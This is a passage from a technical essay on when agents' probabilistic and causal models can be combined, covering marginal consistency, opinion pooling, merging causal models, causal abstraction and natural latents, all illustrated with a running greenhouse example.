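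A trader could make money from the conflict without knowing anything about greenhouses. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol will each buy or sell bets that pay 1 if they come true, at prices equal to their own probabilities. The trader sells Alice a bet for 0.50 that the heater is on and the greenhouse is warm, and sells Bob one for 0.30 that the greenhouse is warm and the plants wilt. She then buys a bet from Bob for 0.60 that the greenhouse is warm, and one from Carol for 0.10 that the heater is on and the plants wilt. She has taken in 0.80 and spent 0.70. In all eight possible states, the bets she holds pay at least as much as the ones she sold, so she is certain to gain at least 0.10.

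Jha and Nechita study how common such conflicts are when we fix the probability of each variable and draw the pairwise tables uniformly at random from those that match these probabilities. With the greenhouse's probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the tables fit together about 48% of the time. Models from agents who observe the same world should fit together much more often than random tables, but agreement in pairs is still weak evidence that three models fit together.

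### Vorob'ev's condition

Agents can tell in advance whether pairwise agreement will be enough by comparing which variables each of them models. Their arrangement is *acyclic* if the agents can be added one at a time, in some order, so that the variables each new agent shares with earlier agents all belong to one of those earlier agents. Vorob'ev's theorem states that if the arrangement is acyclic, models that agree in pairs always have a joint distribution. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) reports that Vorob'ev announced the result in 1959 and published the proof in 1962.

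*Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) outlines the proof, which applies the two-model formula repeatedly. Suppose Dave models wilting and the price of tomatoes. The only variable he shares with Alice and Bob is wilting, which is in Bob's model. The joint model of Alice and Bob has Bob's distribution as a marginal, so if Dave agrees with Bob, he also agrees with the joint model, and the formula can add him. This argument fails for Carol, who shares H with Alice and W with Bob, because neither of their models contains both variables. Adding the models in a different order doesn't help.

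Conversely, for any cyclic arrangement, some distributions agree in pairs but have no joint distribution. Atserias and Kolaitis prove both directions for a broader class of tables that includes ordinary databases. Models in a cyclic arrangement can still fit together. If Carol's figure had been 0.3, all three models would have.

Adding someone who observes all three variables would make the arrangement acyclic. With Carol's figure at 0.1, that person would have to disagree with at least one of the others about some pair of variables, so comparing the models in pairs would then reveal the conflict.

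### Testing for a joint model

In a cyclic arrangement, the agents have to look for a joint distribution directly. Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz (2018), in *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, write this as a linear program, a problem with linear equations and inequalities for which fast algorithms exist:

find v such that Mv = b and v ≥ 0.

Here v lists the unknown probabilities of the joint states, b lists all the probabilities in the agents' tables, and each row of M picks out the joint states whose probabilities add up to the matching entry of b. For Alice, Bob and Carol, there are eight unknowns and twelve equations.

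If no solution exists, most software for linear programs can return a proof of this, called a Farkas certificate. Here a certificate is a set of bets, like the trader's, that is profitable at the agents' own prices and can't lose in any state. Farkas' lemma guarantees that one exists whenever the models don't fit together. Alice, Bob and Carol can use it to see which of their probabilities conflict.

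However, the number of unknowns doubles with every yes/no variable. With 30 variables, the pairwise tables contain only 1,740 numbers, but the program has more than a billion unknowns. Roughgarden and Kearns show how to avoid writing out the whole program in some cases. Their algorithm searches for a certificate instead of a joint distribution. At each step it has a candidate set of bets and must find the state in which the trader would do worst. This is the same task as finding the most probable state of a *Markov network*, a model in which an undirected graph shows which variables depend on each other directly. If we can find that state quickly, we can also quickly test whether the tables fit together. This works for graphs that are trees or nearly trees.

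There is probably no fast method for deciding every case. *Can non-local correlations be discriminated in polynomial time?* (2016) reviews Pitowsky's proof that the problem is NP-complete, even when all variables are yes/no and each table covers just two of them. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and an algorithm for one would make it possible to solve all of them in polynomial time. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) gives the same result for tables over larger groups of variables.

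Confirming that models fit together is easier than confirming that they don't. Roughgarden and Kearns show that when a joint distribution exists, there is always one that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 states, where m is the number of entries in the tables. Anyone can check such a distribution by adding up a few numbers. A certificate of conflict may also be short, but checking it means confirming that the trader can't lose in any of the exponentially many states. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* notes that such claims don't always have short proofs unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

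The problem is harder still when the agents have counts of days instead of probabilities and want to know whether a single log could have produced all the counts. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) proves that this is NP-complete for any fixed cyclic arrangement, so it can be hard even with only three agents if their variables take many values. For acyclic arrangements, the check takes polynomial time.

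### When the overlaps disagree

So far the agents have agreed exactly on what they share, but in practice they almost never will. Even if Alice and Bob sampled the same greenhouse at random, one might find it warm on 59% of days and the other on 61%, and then, strictly speaking, no joint model exists.

For small discrepancies like this, the agents can look for the closest tables that do fit together. Roughgarden and Kearns measure closeness by the sum of the absolute changes to the entries, and show that finding the best repair also reduces to finding the most probable state of a Markov network. *Relaxed Marginal Consistency for Differentially Private Query Answering* (2021) uses a repair that takes less computation, for tables that contain noise added to protect privacy. It requires the tables to agree only on certain overlaps, because enforcing a full joint distribution becomes infeasible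 as the number of tables grows. After such a repair, the tables could still conflict in the way Carol's does.

Larger disagreements may be worth keeping. The models in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020) can hold conflicting beliefs, so an agent can notice a conflict and look up the answer before settling on a compromise. But according to *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023), computing such a model's degree of inconsistency to high precision is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

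If the agents can't look up the answer, they can combine their opinions with a formula. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, describe the two most common ones. Each agent i has a weight αᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the agents' probabilities for each state:

P₀(ω) = Σ αᵢ Pᵢ(ω).

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

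P₀(ω) ∝ Π Pᵢ(ω)^αᵢ.

In the greenhouse, Alice and Bob only need to pool the temperature. If Bob had given a warm greenhouse a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6, the linear pool with equal weights would give 0.70 and the logarithmic pool 0.71. They could then attach Alice's heater probabilities and Bob's wilting probabilities for each temperature, as before. This is reasonable only if those conditional probabilities are the same in both logs, which may not be true if one log is from winter and the other from summer.

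### What each pool preserves

The two pools differ more when the agents model several of the same variables. The next table uses an example from Pennock and Wellman, with the heater and blight as the two events. Alice and Bob agree that the events are independent but disagree about how likely each is.

| | Alice | Bob | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on, blight | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.367 |
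| Heater on, no blight | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.300 |
| Heater off, blight | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Heater off, no blight | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Alice and Bob agree that the heater being on and blight are independent, but the linear pool makes them dependent. It gives the heater being on a probability of 0.65, blight 0.55, and both together 0.365, whereas independence would require 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575. The result also depends on whether they pool before or after learning new facts. If they pool first and then discover blight, the probability that the heater is on becomes 0.365/0.55 = 0.664. If they discover blight first, Alice still assigns 0.5 and Bob 0.8, which average to 0.65. The logarithmic pool gives 2/3 in either order and keeps the two events independent.

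But the logarithmic pool depends on how finely the agents divide the world. Suppose Alice gives probability 0.4 to wilting from heat, 0.1 to wilting from blight and 0.5 to no wilting. Bob gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both therefore give wilting a total probability of 0.5. The square roots of the products are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which rescale to 0.22, 0.22 and 0.56, so the pooled probability of wilting is only 0.44. If they hadn't distinguished the two causes, it would have stayed at 0.5. The linear pool gives 0.5 in both cases.

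No pool has all of these advantages. Pennock and Wellman cite a proof by Christian Genest that a pooling rule must violate at least one of four conditions:

- Pooling the full tables and then reading off an event's probability gives the same result as pooling the probabilities of that event.
- Pooling and then updating on evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling.
- If all agents have the same distribution, the pool leaves it unchanged.
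- No agent's distribution is always the result.

Pennock and Wellman call the third condition, unanimity, "seemingly incontrovertible", but it leads to the wrong answer in the example of the coins from the drawer. Alice and Bob each said 2/3 after seeing separate tosses, so both pools would return 2/3 instead of the correct 4/5. The pools therefore seem better suited to agents who interpret the same evidence differently than to agents with separate evidence.

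### Merging Bayesian networks

Large models are usually written as *Bayesian networks*, in which each variable has arrows coming from its *parents* and a table of its probabilities for each combination of the parents' values. Alice's network is H → T and Bob's is T → W. Joining them at T gives H → T → W, the model in which P(H = 1, W = 1) is 0.275.

Merging becomes much harder when the networks cover the same variables with different probabilities. Logarithmic pooling, for example, can change the arrows even when everyone agrees on them. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the heater and sunshine are independent, that each has probability 0.5, and that both affect the temperature. They also agree about the temperature except when the heater is on and the sun is shining. In that case, Alice expects a warm greenhouse with probability 0.9, while Bob, who thinks the vents will open, says 0.1. The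 logarithmic pool reduces the probability of states about which the agents disagree. Here it lowers the probability of heater and sunshine together from 0.25 to 0.17, so they are no longer independent.

Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule can preserve every independence between pairs of the basic variables that all agents accept, while also satisfying unanimity, having no dictator, and making the ratio of two states' probabilities depend only on the agents' probabilities for those two states. The linear and logarithmic pools both meet the last three conditions, so neither can preserve every such independence.

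Another method merges the networks one table at a time, but the result depends on which way the arrows point. In Pennock and Wellman's example, two agents give the first event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. They give the second event 0.4 and 0.8 if the first occurs, and 0.6 and 0.3 if it doesn't. Averaging each table gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 that both events occur. If both agents reverse the arrow without changing their joint distributions, averaging the new tables gives 0.333. Pennock and Wellman show that every table-by-table rule has this problem unless it violates unanimity or has a dictator.

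Markov networks are easier to merge. If all agents accept that a variable is independent of everything else given its neighbours, the logarithmic pool preserves that independence. When their graphs differ, the merged graph needs an edge wherever at least one agent has one. Agents with Bayesian networks can use this method too. They link the parents of each variable to each other, drop the arrowheads, combine the graphs and convert the result back to a Bayesian network. But the merged network can be exponentially larger than the originals.

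Combining the arrows directly can create a loop, which a Bayesian network can't have. This happens if Alice has H → T because the heater warms the air, and Bob has T → H because a thermostat switches the heater on. To remove the loop, someone must reverse an arrow, and each reversal can require new arrows elsewhere to avoid asserting false independences. In *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks*, Matzkevich and Abramson (2013) prove that finding the smallest set of arrows to reverse is NP-hard even for two networks, as are related ways of keeping the merged network small. They conclude that finding a good merged network requires heuristics.

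Agents who accept the linear pool don't need to merge their networks. A merged network would generally need an arrow between every pair of variables, which defeats the purpose of having a network. The pooled probability of any event is the average of the agents' own probabilities for it, so Alice and Bob can keep separate networks, compute the probability in each, and average the results. For a conditional probability, they average the numerator and the denominator separately and then divide.

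## When can two causal models be merged?

Alice and Bob can use a joint distribution to predict what they will see if they only watch the greenhouse, but acting on a plan changes what happens in it. Suppose half of all days are hot, and the gardener opens the vents on exactly those days. On a hot day, the plants wilt if the vents are closed or if the plants are weak, which they are 30% of the time. On cool days they never wilt. Alice and Bob will find that plants wilt on 30% of days with open vents and on none with closed vents. These figures are correct, but someone who planned from them alone would keep the vents shut, and the plants would then wilt on every hot day.

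### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that describes how each variable gets its value. *Exogenous* variables get theirs from outside the model. Here these are O, whether it is hot outside, and K, whether the plants are weak. *Endogenous* variables each have an equation. For the vents (V, where 1 means open) and wilting (W), the equations are

V = O

W = 1 if O = 1 and either V = 0 or K = 1, and otherwise W = 0.

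The equations work in one direction, like assignments. If an equation sets the vents according to the weather, moving the vents doesn't change the weather. The variables an equation depends on are the *parents* of the variable it determines, and drawing an arrow to each variable from each of its parents gives the model's causal graph. All the work below assumes this graph has no loops.

An *intervention*, written do(V = 0), replaces the equation for V with V = 0 and leaves the other equations alone. The second equation then reduces to W = O, so

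P(W = 1 | V = 0) = 0, but P(W = 1 | do(V = 0)) = 0.5.

We can also use the equations to answer *counterfactual* questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. If the plants wilted yesterday with the vents open, it must have been hot and the plants weak, so they would also have wilted with the vents closed. A common model for planning therefore has to preserve what each agent knows about interventions, and sometimes about counterfactuals.

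### Merging models that differ in detail

*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) considers a policymaker who consults several experts, each with a causal model. If the experts still had their data, learning a new model from all of it would be better, but often they can offer only a model built from years of experience.

Suppose Alice and Bob have the following equations, where H is the heater, S is sunshine, T is a warm greenhouse and Y is a poor crop:

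- Alice: T = 1 if H = 1 or S = 1, and W = T.
- Bob: W = H, and Y = W.

Both have an equation for wilting, and the equations differ. Alice's model *dominates* Bob's with respect to W if it has at least as much information about what causes wilting. In the strict version, this means three things:

1. The parents of W in Bob's model are exactly those of his variables from which Alice's graph has a path to W that avoids his other variables.
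2. Every path in Alice's graph from an exogenous variable to W goes through one of those parents.
3. If Alice and Bob set all the other variables they share to the same values, W comes out the same in both models.

The first condition holds because W's only parent in Bob's model is H, and Alice's path H → T → W just adds a step that Bob left out. The second fails because sunshine can make the plants wilt without the heater. If Bob had ever seen them wilt like this, for no apparent reason, he would presumably have added a variable to explain it, so perhaps he only visits at night.

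Alrajeh and colleagues have a weaker version for cases like this. It keeps the first condition but fixes a *default value* for each exogenous variable that only one expert models. The two models then have to agree about W only when those variables have their default values. If the default is no sunshine, Alice's equations reduce to W = H, which is Bob's equation, so her model dominates his.

Two models are *compatible* if they allow the same values for every shared variable, and if one of them dominates the other for each shared variable that has an equation. Alice's model can dominate for one variable and Bob's for another. The merged model takes the equation for each shared variable from the dominant model, and copies the remaining equations from whichever model has them. For the greenhouse this gives

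T = 1 if H = 1 or S = 1, W = T, and Y = W.

Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model never has loops and that it preserves which variables directly or indirectly cause which others. Any statement about Alice's endogenous variables, including one about the effects of interventions, is true in her model exactly when it is true in the merged model. The same holds for Bob's, as long as the exogenous variables missing from his model have their default values. So, unlike the merged tomato ontologies, the merged model is essentially a conservative extension of each original. With it, Alice and Bob can also predict that a sunny day will spoil the crop with the heater off, which neither could have known alone.

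All this assumes, as Alrajeh and colleagues state explicitly, that experts who use the same variable name mean the same thing by it. Alice and Bob therefore need to match their vocabularies first, or they may think they disagree about causes when they are only using a word differently.

### Experts who contradict each other

Many pairs of models are incompatible. In one of Alrajeh and colleagues' examples, an aid agency asks two experts about the causes of famine. Both think rainfall affects the harvest, which in turn affects famine. The first thinks political conflict causes famine only by damaging the harvest, while the second thinks conflict causes famine directly and has no effect on the harvest. If we hold the harvest fixed and vary the conflict, famine can change in the second model but not in the first. Neither model dominates the other, so the agency can't merge them.

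The agency can still weigh incompatible models. Suppose a third expert agrees with the second but adds that government corruption leads to conflict. The second and third models are compatible, and merging them gives the third. The agency has confidence 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in the three experts, and treats these as independent probabilities. For each set of experts, it calculates the probability that those experts are right and the others are wrong. It then discards the sets whose models are incompatible, along with the case in which nobody is right. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.56, and dividing each by this total gives the final weights.

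| Experts who are right | Before rescaling | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only the second | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only the third | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| The second and third | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The probability that conflict affects famine by some route other than the harvest is therefore 0.86. To find the probability that a particular intervention works, the agency adds up the weights of the models in which it works. I am wary of the independence assumption, since experts who trained on the same literature tend to make the same mistakes.

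Some incompatible models may not really conflict. Two experts on radicalisation in American prisons, one describing Pennsylvania and the other Texas, both think it depends partly on disorder. The first attributes disorder to corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around. The second attributes it to rising prisoner numbers, prisoners who help keep order, and deprivation. All six causes could be real, but the two models don't determine how they combine. For such cases, Alrajeh and colleagues propose a weaker form of compatibility, which leaves gaps in the merged equation, so some questions have no answer. Alternatively, the policymaker can split both models into parts and merge only the compatible ones.

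### An impossibility result

Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2014 that no rule for merging causal graphs can meet four conditions, even if all experts use the same variables:

- The rule accepts any combination of loop-free graphs and can produce any loop-free graph.
- The result never has a loop.
- Whether the result has an arrow from B to C depends only on which experts draw that arrow, and the rule is neutral in a certain sense.
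- No single expert determines the result.

Majority voting shows how such conditions can clash. Suppose Alice thinks that the heater warms the air and that warm air makes plants wilt (H → T → W). Bob agrees about warm air, and thinks that the gardener adjusts the heater when plants wilt (T → W → H). Carol agrees with Bob about the gardener and with Alice about the heater (W → H → T). None of their models has a loop, but each arrow gets two votes out of three, so the merged model includes all three arrows, which form a loop.

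Alrajeh and colleagues reply that their method meets every condition except neutrality. When two compatible models have the same variables, the merged model has an arrow only if both experts draw it. This rule isn't neutral as Bradley, Dietrich and List define the term, but Alrajeh and colleagues find it reasonable and reject the requirement. They also count the first condition as met, which seems generous because incompatible models have no merged model. Alice, Bob and Carol would end up with a weighted list of models, which may be the best anyone can do when people contradict each other.

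### Experts who studied different things

An expert may leave an arrow out of a causal model because she tested for an effect and found none, or because she never checked. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) distinguish these cases in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* by recording which possible causes each expert considered for each variable.

In one example, two chemists study a reaction that depends on the amounts of two reactants, A and B. The first chemist specialises in the reaction itself. She finds that it occurs if A + B is at least 9 when it is freezing, 5 when it is cool and 4 when it is hot. The second never considered temperature as a cause of the reaction, and thinks that A + B always has to be at least 5. But he specialises in how B forms, and knows that freezing adds 2 to the supply of B, an effect she never considered.

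One model *can explain* another with respect to a variable if three conditions hold. Both models must allow the same values for the variable. The first expert must have considered every possible cause that the second did. And for any setting of the second expert's causes, the result he expects must be possible in the first expert's model under some circumstances. The first chemist can explain the second's threshold of 5 because she would expect it if he worked in cool conditions. He can explain her results about B in the same way. So the combined model uses her equation for the reaction and his for B.

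The combined model corrects both chemists' predictions. Suppose it is freezing and someone sets A to 4. If the basic supply of B is 3, freezing raises it to 5, and the total of 9 is just enough for a reaction. The first chemist would have counted only 7 and predicted no reaction. If the basic supply is 2, the total is 8, so there is no reaction, but the second chemist would have predicted one. Under Alrajeh and colleagues' definition, the two chemists' models are incompatible.

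The requirement that a result be possible "under some circumstances" is quite easy to meet. If one expert thinks that C is the sum of three numbers, another could explain this with C = D, as long as D happens to equal that sum every time. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore suggest counting how many different circumstances an explanation needs, and giving less weight to combinations that need many. Combining models in this way can also create loops. If one expert has A → B and C → D, and the other has B → C and D → A, neither graph has a loop but the combined graph does. Overlaying the two graphs before combining the models is a quick way to check for loops.

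### When one model rules out another

Some causal models fit an agent's own data perfectly but can't be part of any joint model. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) study this causal version of the marginal problem in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, asking which joint causal models agree with the individual ones even about counterfactuals.

Their main example can be adapted to the greenhouse. Alice studies a fertiliser and finds that half of the fertilised plants wilt, and so do half of the unfertilised ones. Two different models fit her data. In one, the fertiliser makes no difference to any plant. In the other, it matters to every plant, but half of them wilt only with fertiliser and the other half only without it. No experiment on fertiliser alone can tell these models apart, because nobody can observe the same plant both with and without fertiliser.

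Bob has studied blight and found that 60% of plants have it and that plants without it never wilt. Nobody has recorded fertiliser and blight together, but Bob's result still narrows down Alice's models. The 40% of plants without blight stay healthy with or without fertiliser. Exactly half the plants wilted in each of Alice's groups, so the number of plants that wilt regardless of fertiliser must equal the number that stay healthy regardless. Each of these groups therefore makes up at least 40% of plants, and the fertiliser can change the outcome for at most 20%. If only 50% of plants had blight, the fertiliser couldn't change the outcome for any plant.

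This argument assumes that Alice and Bob know the causal graph, that the fertiliser and blight are independent, and that no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables. Under these assumptions, the possible models are the solutions to a set of linear equations and inequalities, much as in the statistical marginal problem.

Gresele and colleagues simulated random cases with two yes/no causes. Combining the two datasets narrowed the range of individual models at least 30% of the time, and occasionally by more than half. They also prove that, in this setting, if any joint model exists, one exists that combines the individual models in which each cause affects as few cases as the data allow. So a second dataset can show that a cause matters less than someone thought, but it can't rule out the model in which that cause matters least. Larger problems quickly become hard to compute, because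 a yes/no effect can depend on two yes/no causes in 16 ways and on four in 65,536.

### Models at different levels of detail

Two agents may have no variable in common because one of them divides the world more finely. *Causal abstraction* relates a detailed model to a coarser one by mapping each group of detailed variables to a coarse variable, and the group's values to that variable's values. For example, it might map the numbers of red deer and fallow deer to the total number of deer.

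A good abstraction gives the same result whether we intervene in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. The *consistency error* is the largest distance between the two resulting distributions, over every choice of which coarse variables to set and which to observe. If it is zero, the abstraction is consistent. This is similar to de la Rue's condition on systems that change over time.

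Even a natural-looking abstraction can fail this test. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) simulate a forest in which each fallow deer reduces the number of squirrels by 0.5, while red deer have no effect on squirrels. Adding 100 fallow deer therefore leaves 50 fewer squirrels. A coarse model that includes only the total number of deer can't distinguish this from adding 100 red deer, so its consistency error can't be zero. They allow nonzero error because some may be tolerable in practice.

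Schooltink and Zennaro introduce *causal embeddings*, which map a detailed model to only part of a coarse one, whereas an ordinary abstraction has to cover the whole coarse model. Suppose we want a model of how predators and human hunters affect deer and squirrels. One group of researchers has modelled humans, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another has modelled wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The embedding of the first model keeps humans, deer and squirrels and drops the berry bushes. The embedding of the second adds wolves and eagles together as predators, and red deer and fallow deer together as deer.

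The coarse model combines a common abstraction with a common extension. It does not distinguish wolves from eagles, but it covers both humans and predators, which neither detailed model does. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that if every detailed variable is represented in the coarse model and all the embeddings are consistent, the coarse model solves the marginal problem for models at different resolutions.

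Even when a merged model exists, it may not be the only one. Schooltink and Zennaro give an example with one model of X → Y and another of Y → Z. Both embeddings are consistent, but many distributions for Z given X and Y remain possible. Alice and Bob had the same problem with the heater and the plants. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the solution is unique if at least one embedding constrains every causal arrow and every hidden common cause.

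The same maps can merge datasets. Schooltink and Zennaro drew 2,000 samples for one detailed model and 4,000 for the other, translated both sets to the coarse level and estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero when the estimate equals the true distribution. The error was 0.34 with the 2,000 samples, 0.77 with the 4,000 and 0.22 with all 6,000. They attribute the merged data's lower error to its larger sample size, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the 4,000 samples gave a larger error than the 2,000.

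They also estimated the joint distribution of humans and predators, which neither dataset contains, by filling in each missing value from the two most similar samples. They describe this as a naive method, chosen for illustration. It always produces an answer, even when the data are consistent with many joint distributions.

### Networks of agents

With many agents, even a coarse model that covers everyone may not be achievable. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, let each agent keep its own causal model and link two agents if their models share a consistent abstraction. Alice receives Bob's knowledge translated into the shared abstraction and then into her own terms, so she doesn't get any detail that the abstraction leaves out. Agents without a direct link can communicate along a path of links, but each agent on the path filters what it passes on.

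The mathematics comes from *sheaf theory*, which studies when local pieces of information fit together into a global whole. A sheaf on a network consists of a set of possible models for each agent, a set of more abstract models for each link, and a translation from each agent's models to those of each of its links. In this framework, global knowledge requires a *global section*, which is a choice of one model per agent such that the two agents on every link translate their models into the same abstract model.

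A global section is weaker than a joint model. In the earlier example, Alice, Bob and Carol's tables agreed on every shared variable but had no joint distribution. Those tables still form a global section if each link carries only the variable that the two agents share. D'Acunto and Battiloro might not see this as a problem, because they consider it a mistake to ask for the one true causal model of a system. But agents who want to plan together need to know whether any single model is consistent with what all of them believe.

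D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026), in *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks*, present an algorithm that learns such a network from the agents' probability distributions. It works out which models are abstractions of which others, and finds the translations. It doesn't need the causal graphs, the equations, data from interventions or samples that the agents collected together. But it does assume the following:

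- All the distributions are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve and its counterpart for several variables.
- Each coarse variable is a weighted sum of its own group of detailed variables, and the groups don't overlap.
- Translating a coarse model into a detailed one and back returns the original.
- The user already knows which detailed variables belong to which coarse one.

The algorithm first rules out pairs of models by comparing their variances along their main directions of variation. If a model with three variables has variances of 1, 2 and 5, a model with two variables can be an abstraction of it only if its smaller variance is between 1 and 2 and its larger one is between 2 and 5. The algorithm then looks for a translation between the models in each remaining pair. It skips pairs already linked through a chain of other models, because an abstraction of an abstraction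 is also an abstraction.

On synthetic data, the algorithm found individual translations about as well as earlier methods, and it recovered several network structures when the agents' distributions formed a global section. In *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025) extend the approach to mixtures of Gaussian distributions. They also build a network of five trading agents from real returns on industry portfolios and recover it with high precision. Both network recovery tests used a global section, so neither shows how well the method works when the agents disagree.

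The algorithm also can't check that its translations are causal, because it only uses distributions. It could perfectly match two models that share a distribution but have opposite causal arrows, like Alice's and Bob's models of heat and wilting in the first section.

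## When can one agent's hidden concepts be translated into another's?

Alice and Bob can make identical predictions but explain them with different latents, a problem Wentworth and Lorell take from Quine. So however many forecasts they compare, Alice can't learn from them whether Bob shares her concepts.

Suppose each plant in the greenhouse belongs to a red-leaved or a green-leaved variety, and someone picks two leaves from the same plant. The leaves always match in colour. Alice explains the match by the plant's variety. Bob explains it by the seed packet the plant came from, which works because each of the fifty packets held only one variety. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two leaves. Bob can express Alice's concept in his own terms, because he can work out the variety from the packet, but Alice can't express his, because many packets held the same variety.

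Alice would like to know in advance that Bob will be able to express her concept, whatever latent he turns out to use.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell assume two things about Alice and Bob:

1. They give the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about anything else.
2. Each agent's latent explains all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. For every value λ of the latent,

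P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ).

The second assumption is called *mediation*, and a latent that satisfies it is a mediator. In the example, X₁ and X₂ are complete descriptions of the two leaves, spots included. The variety and the packet are both mediators, because once you know either, you can learn nothing more about one leaf by looking at the other.

A latent Λ satisfies *redundancy* if Alice can read it off either observable alone. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

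Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

One leaf is enough to identify the variety but not the packet, so only the variety passes this test. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can measure it in any small region of the container, and once you know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give you no information about those in a distant one.

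Their main theorem is that *Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, exactly when her latent is natural.*

To prove this, first suppose that Alice's latent is natural, and fix any value of Bob's latent. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. For instance, if a packet produced red plants with probability p, the first leaf would be red and the second green with probability p(1 − p). The leaves always match, so p(1 − p) must be zero, which means p is 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

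Now suppose that Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob could use. One such mediator is X₁ itself, like the complete record of the first batch of die rolls in the first section, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent therefore satisfies redundancy, and we assumed at the start that it satisfies mediation, so it is natural.

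If both agents have natural latents over the same two observables, each latent is a function of the other, so the two latents are the same concept up to relabelling.

The proof also shows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains it. Wentworth and Lorell think this is a reason to expect agents to converge on natural latents without trying to. An agent with limited memory that predicts some observables from others will tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary. Separately trained neural networks often seem to develop similar internal representations, though this could have other causes. The theorem might also reassure a scientist who worries that her concepts will have no place in a future theory. If her theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory has latents that explain everything connecting those parts, her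 natural latents will be functions of the new ones.

The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words refer to which natural latents. It also requires them to share two observables. The original Alice and Bob shared only the temperature, so they would have to agree on a way to split it, perhaps into the readings at the two ends of the greenhouse. The theorem is also only about probabilities, so Alice and Bob could have equivalent latents and still disagree about the effects of interventions, which a good causal abstraction would preserve.

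### Why exact natural latents are rare

Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty, so the two observables must obey a strict constraint, like the matching colours of the leaves. Mediation requires them to be independent apart from that constraint. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when both conditions hold.

Most pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. The red die and the unordered pair of numbers in the first section are one example, because no nontrivial fact can be read off both. The heater and the temperature in Alice's earlier table are another, because the table gives positive probability to all four combinations. Any fact she could read off either variable alone would have to be the same in all four, and a constant can't explain why the heater and the temperature are dependent. The same argument applies to any two dependent variables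 whose joint table has no zeros.

### Approximate natural latents

In practice, the theorem is useful because it tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. The redundancy error ε_red is the most uncertainty about the latent that can remain, on average, after seeing one of the observables. The mediation error ε_med is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know the latent. For two observables, someone who knows a mediator has at most

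ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty left about a redundant latent.

The coin from the first section, which Carol tossed in two batches of 1,000, is an example. Its bias is an exact mediator because the tosses are independent once we know it. The latent to be translated is the side that came up more often in the first batch. Someone with only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this side, so the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. An agent who thinks in terms of biases can therefore nearly always tell which side it was. We can tighten the bound to 0.058 bits by tracking the two redundancy errors separately, since the first batch determines this side exactly and one of the errors is therefore zero.

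A rough calculation gives nearly the same error. A batch of 1,000 tosses locates the bias to within about 0.03, so there is about one bit of uncertainty if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53, and very little otherwise. The prior probability that the bias is in this range is 0.06.

The winning side is not a natural latent. I estimate that the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the winner accounts for less than one bit. The bias accounts for all of it, but a finite batch doesn't determine the bias exactly. Alice could round the bias, but if she rounds coarsely, the batches will remain somewhat dependent given the rounded value, and if she rounds finely, a single batch won't determine that value reliably. Longer batches don't remove this trade-off, because they also share finer information about the bias. But as batches get longer, the errors become small compared with the total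 information shared, which may be good enough.

The error bound also grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell divide the rolls of the loaded die into two batches of 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate observable.

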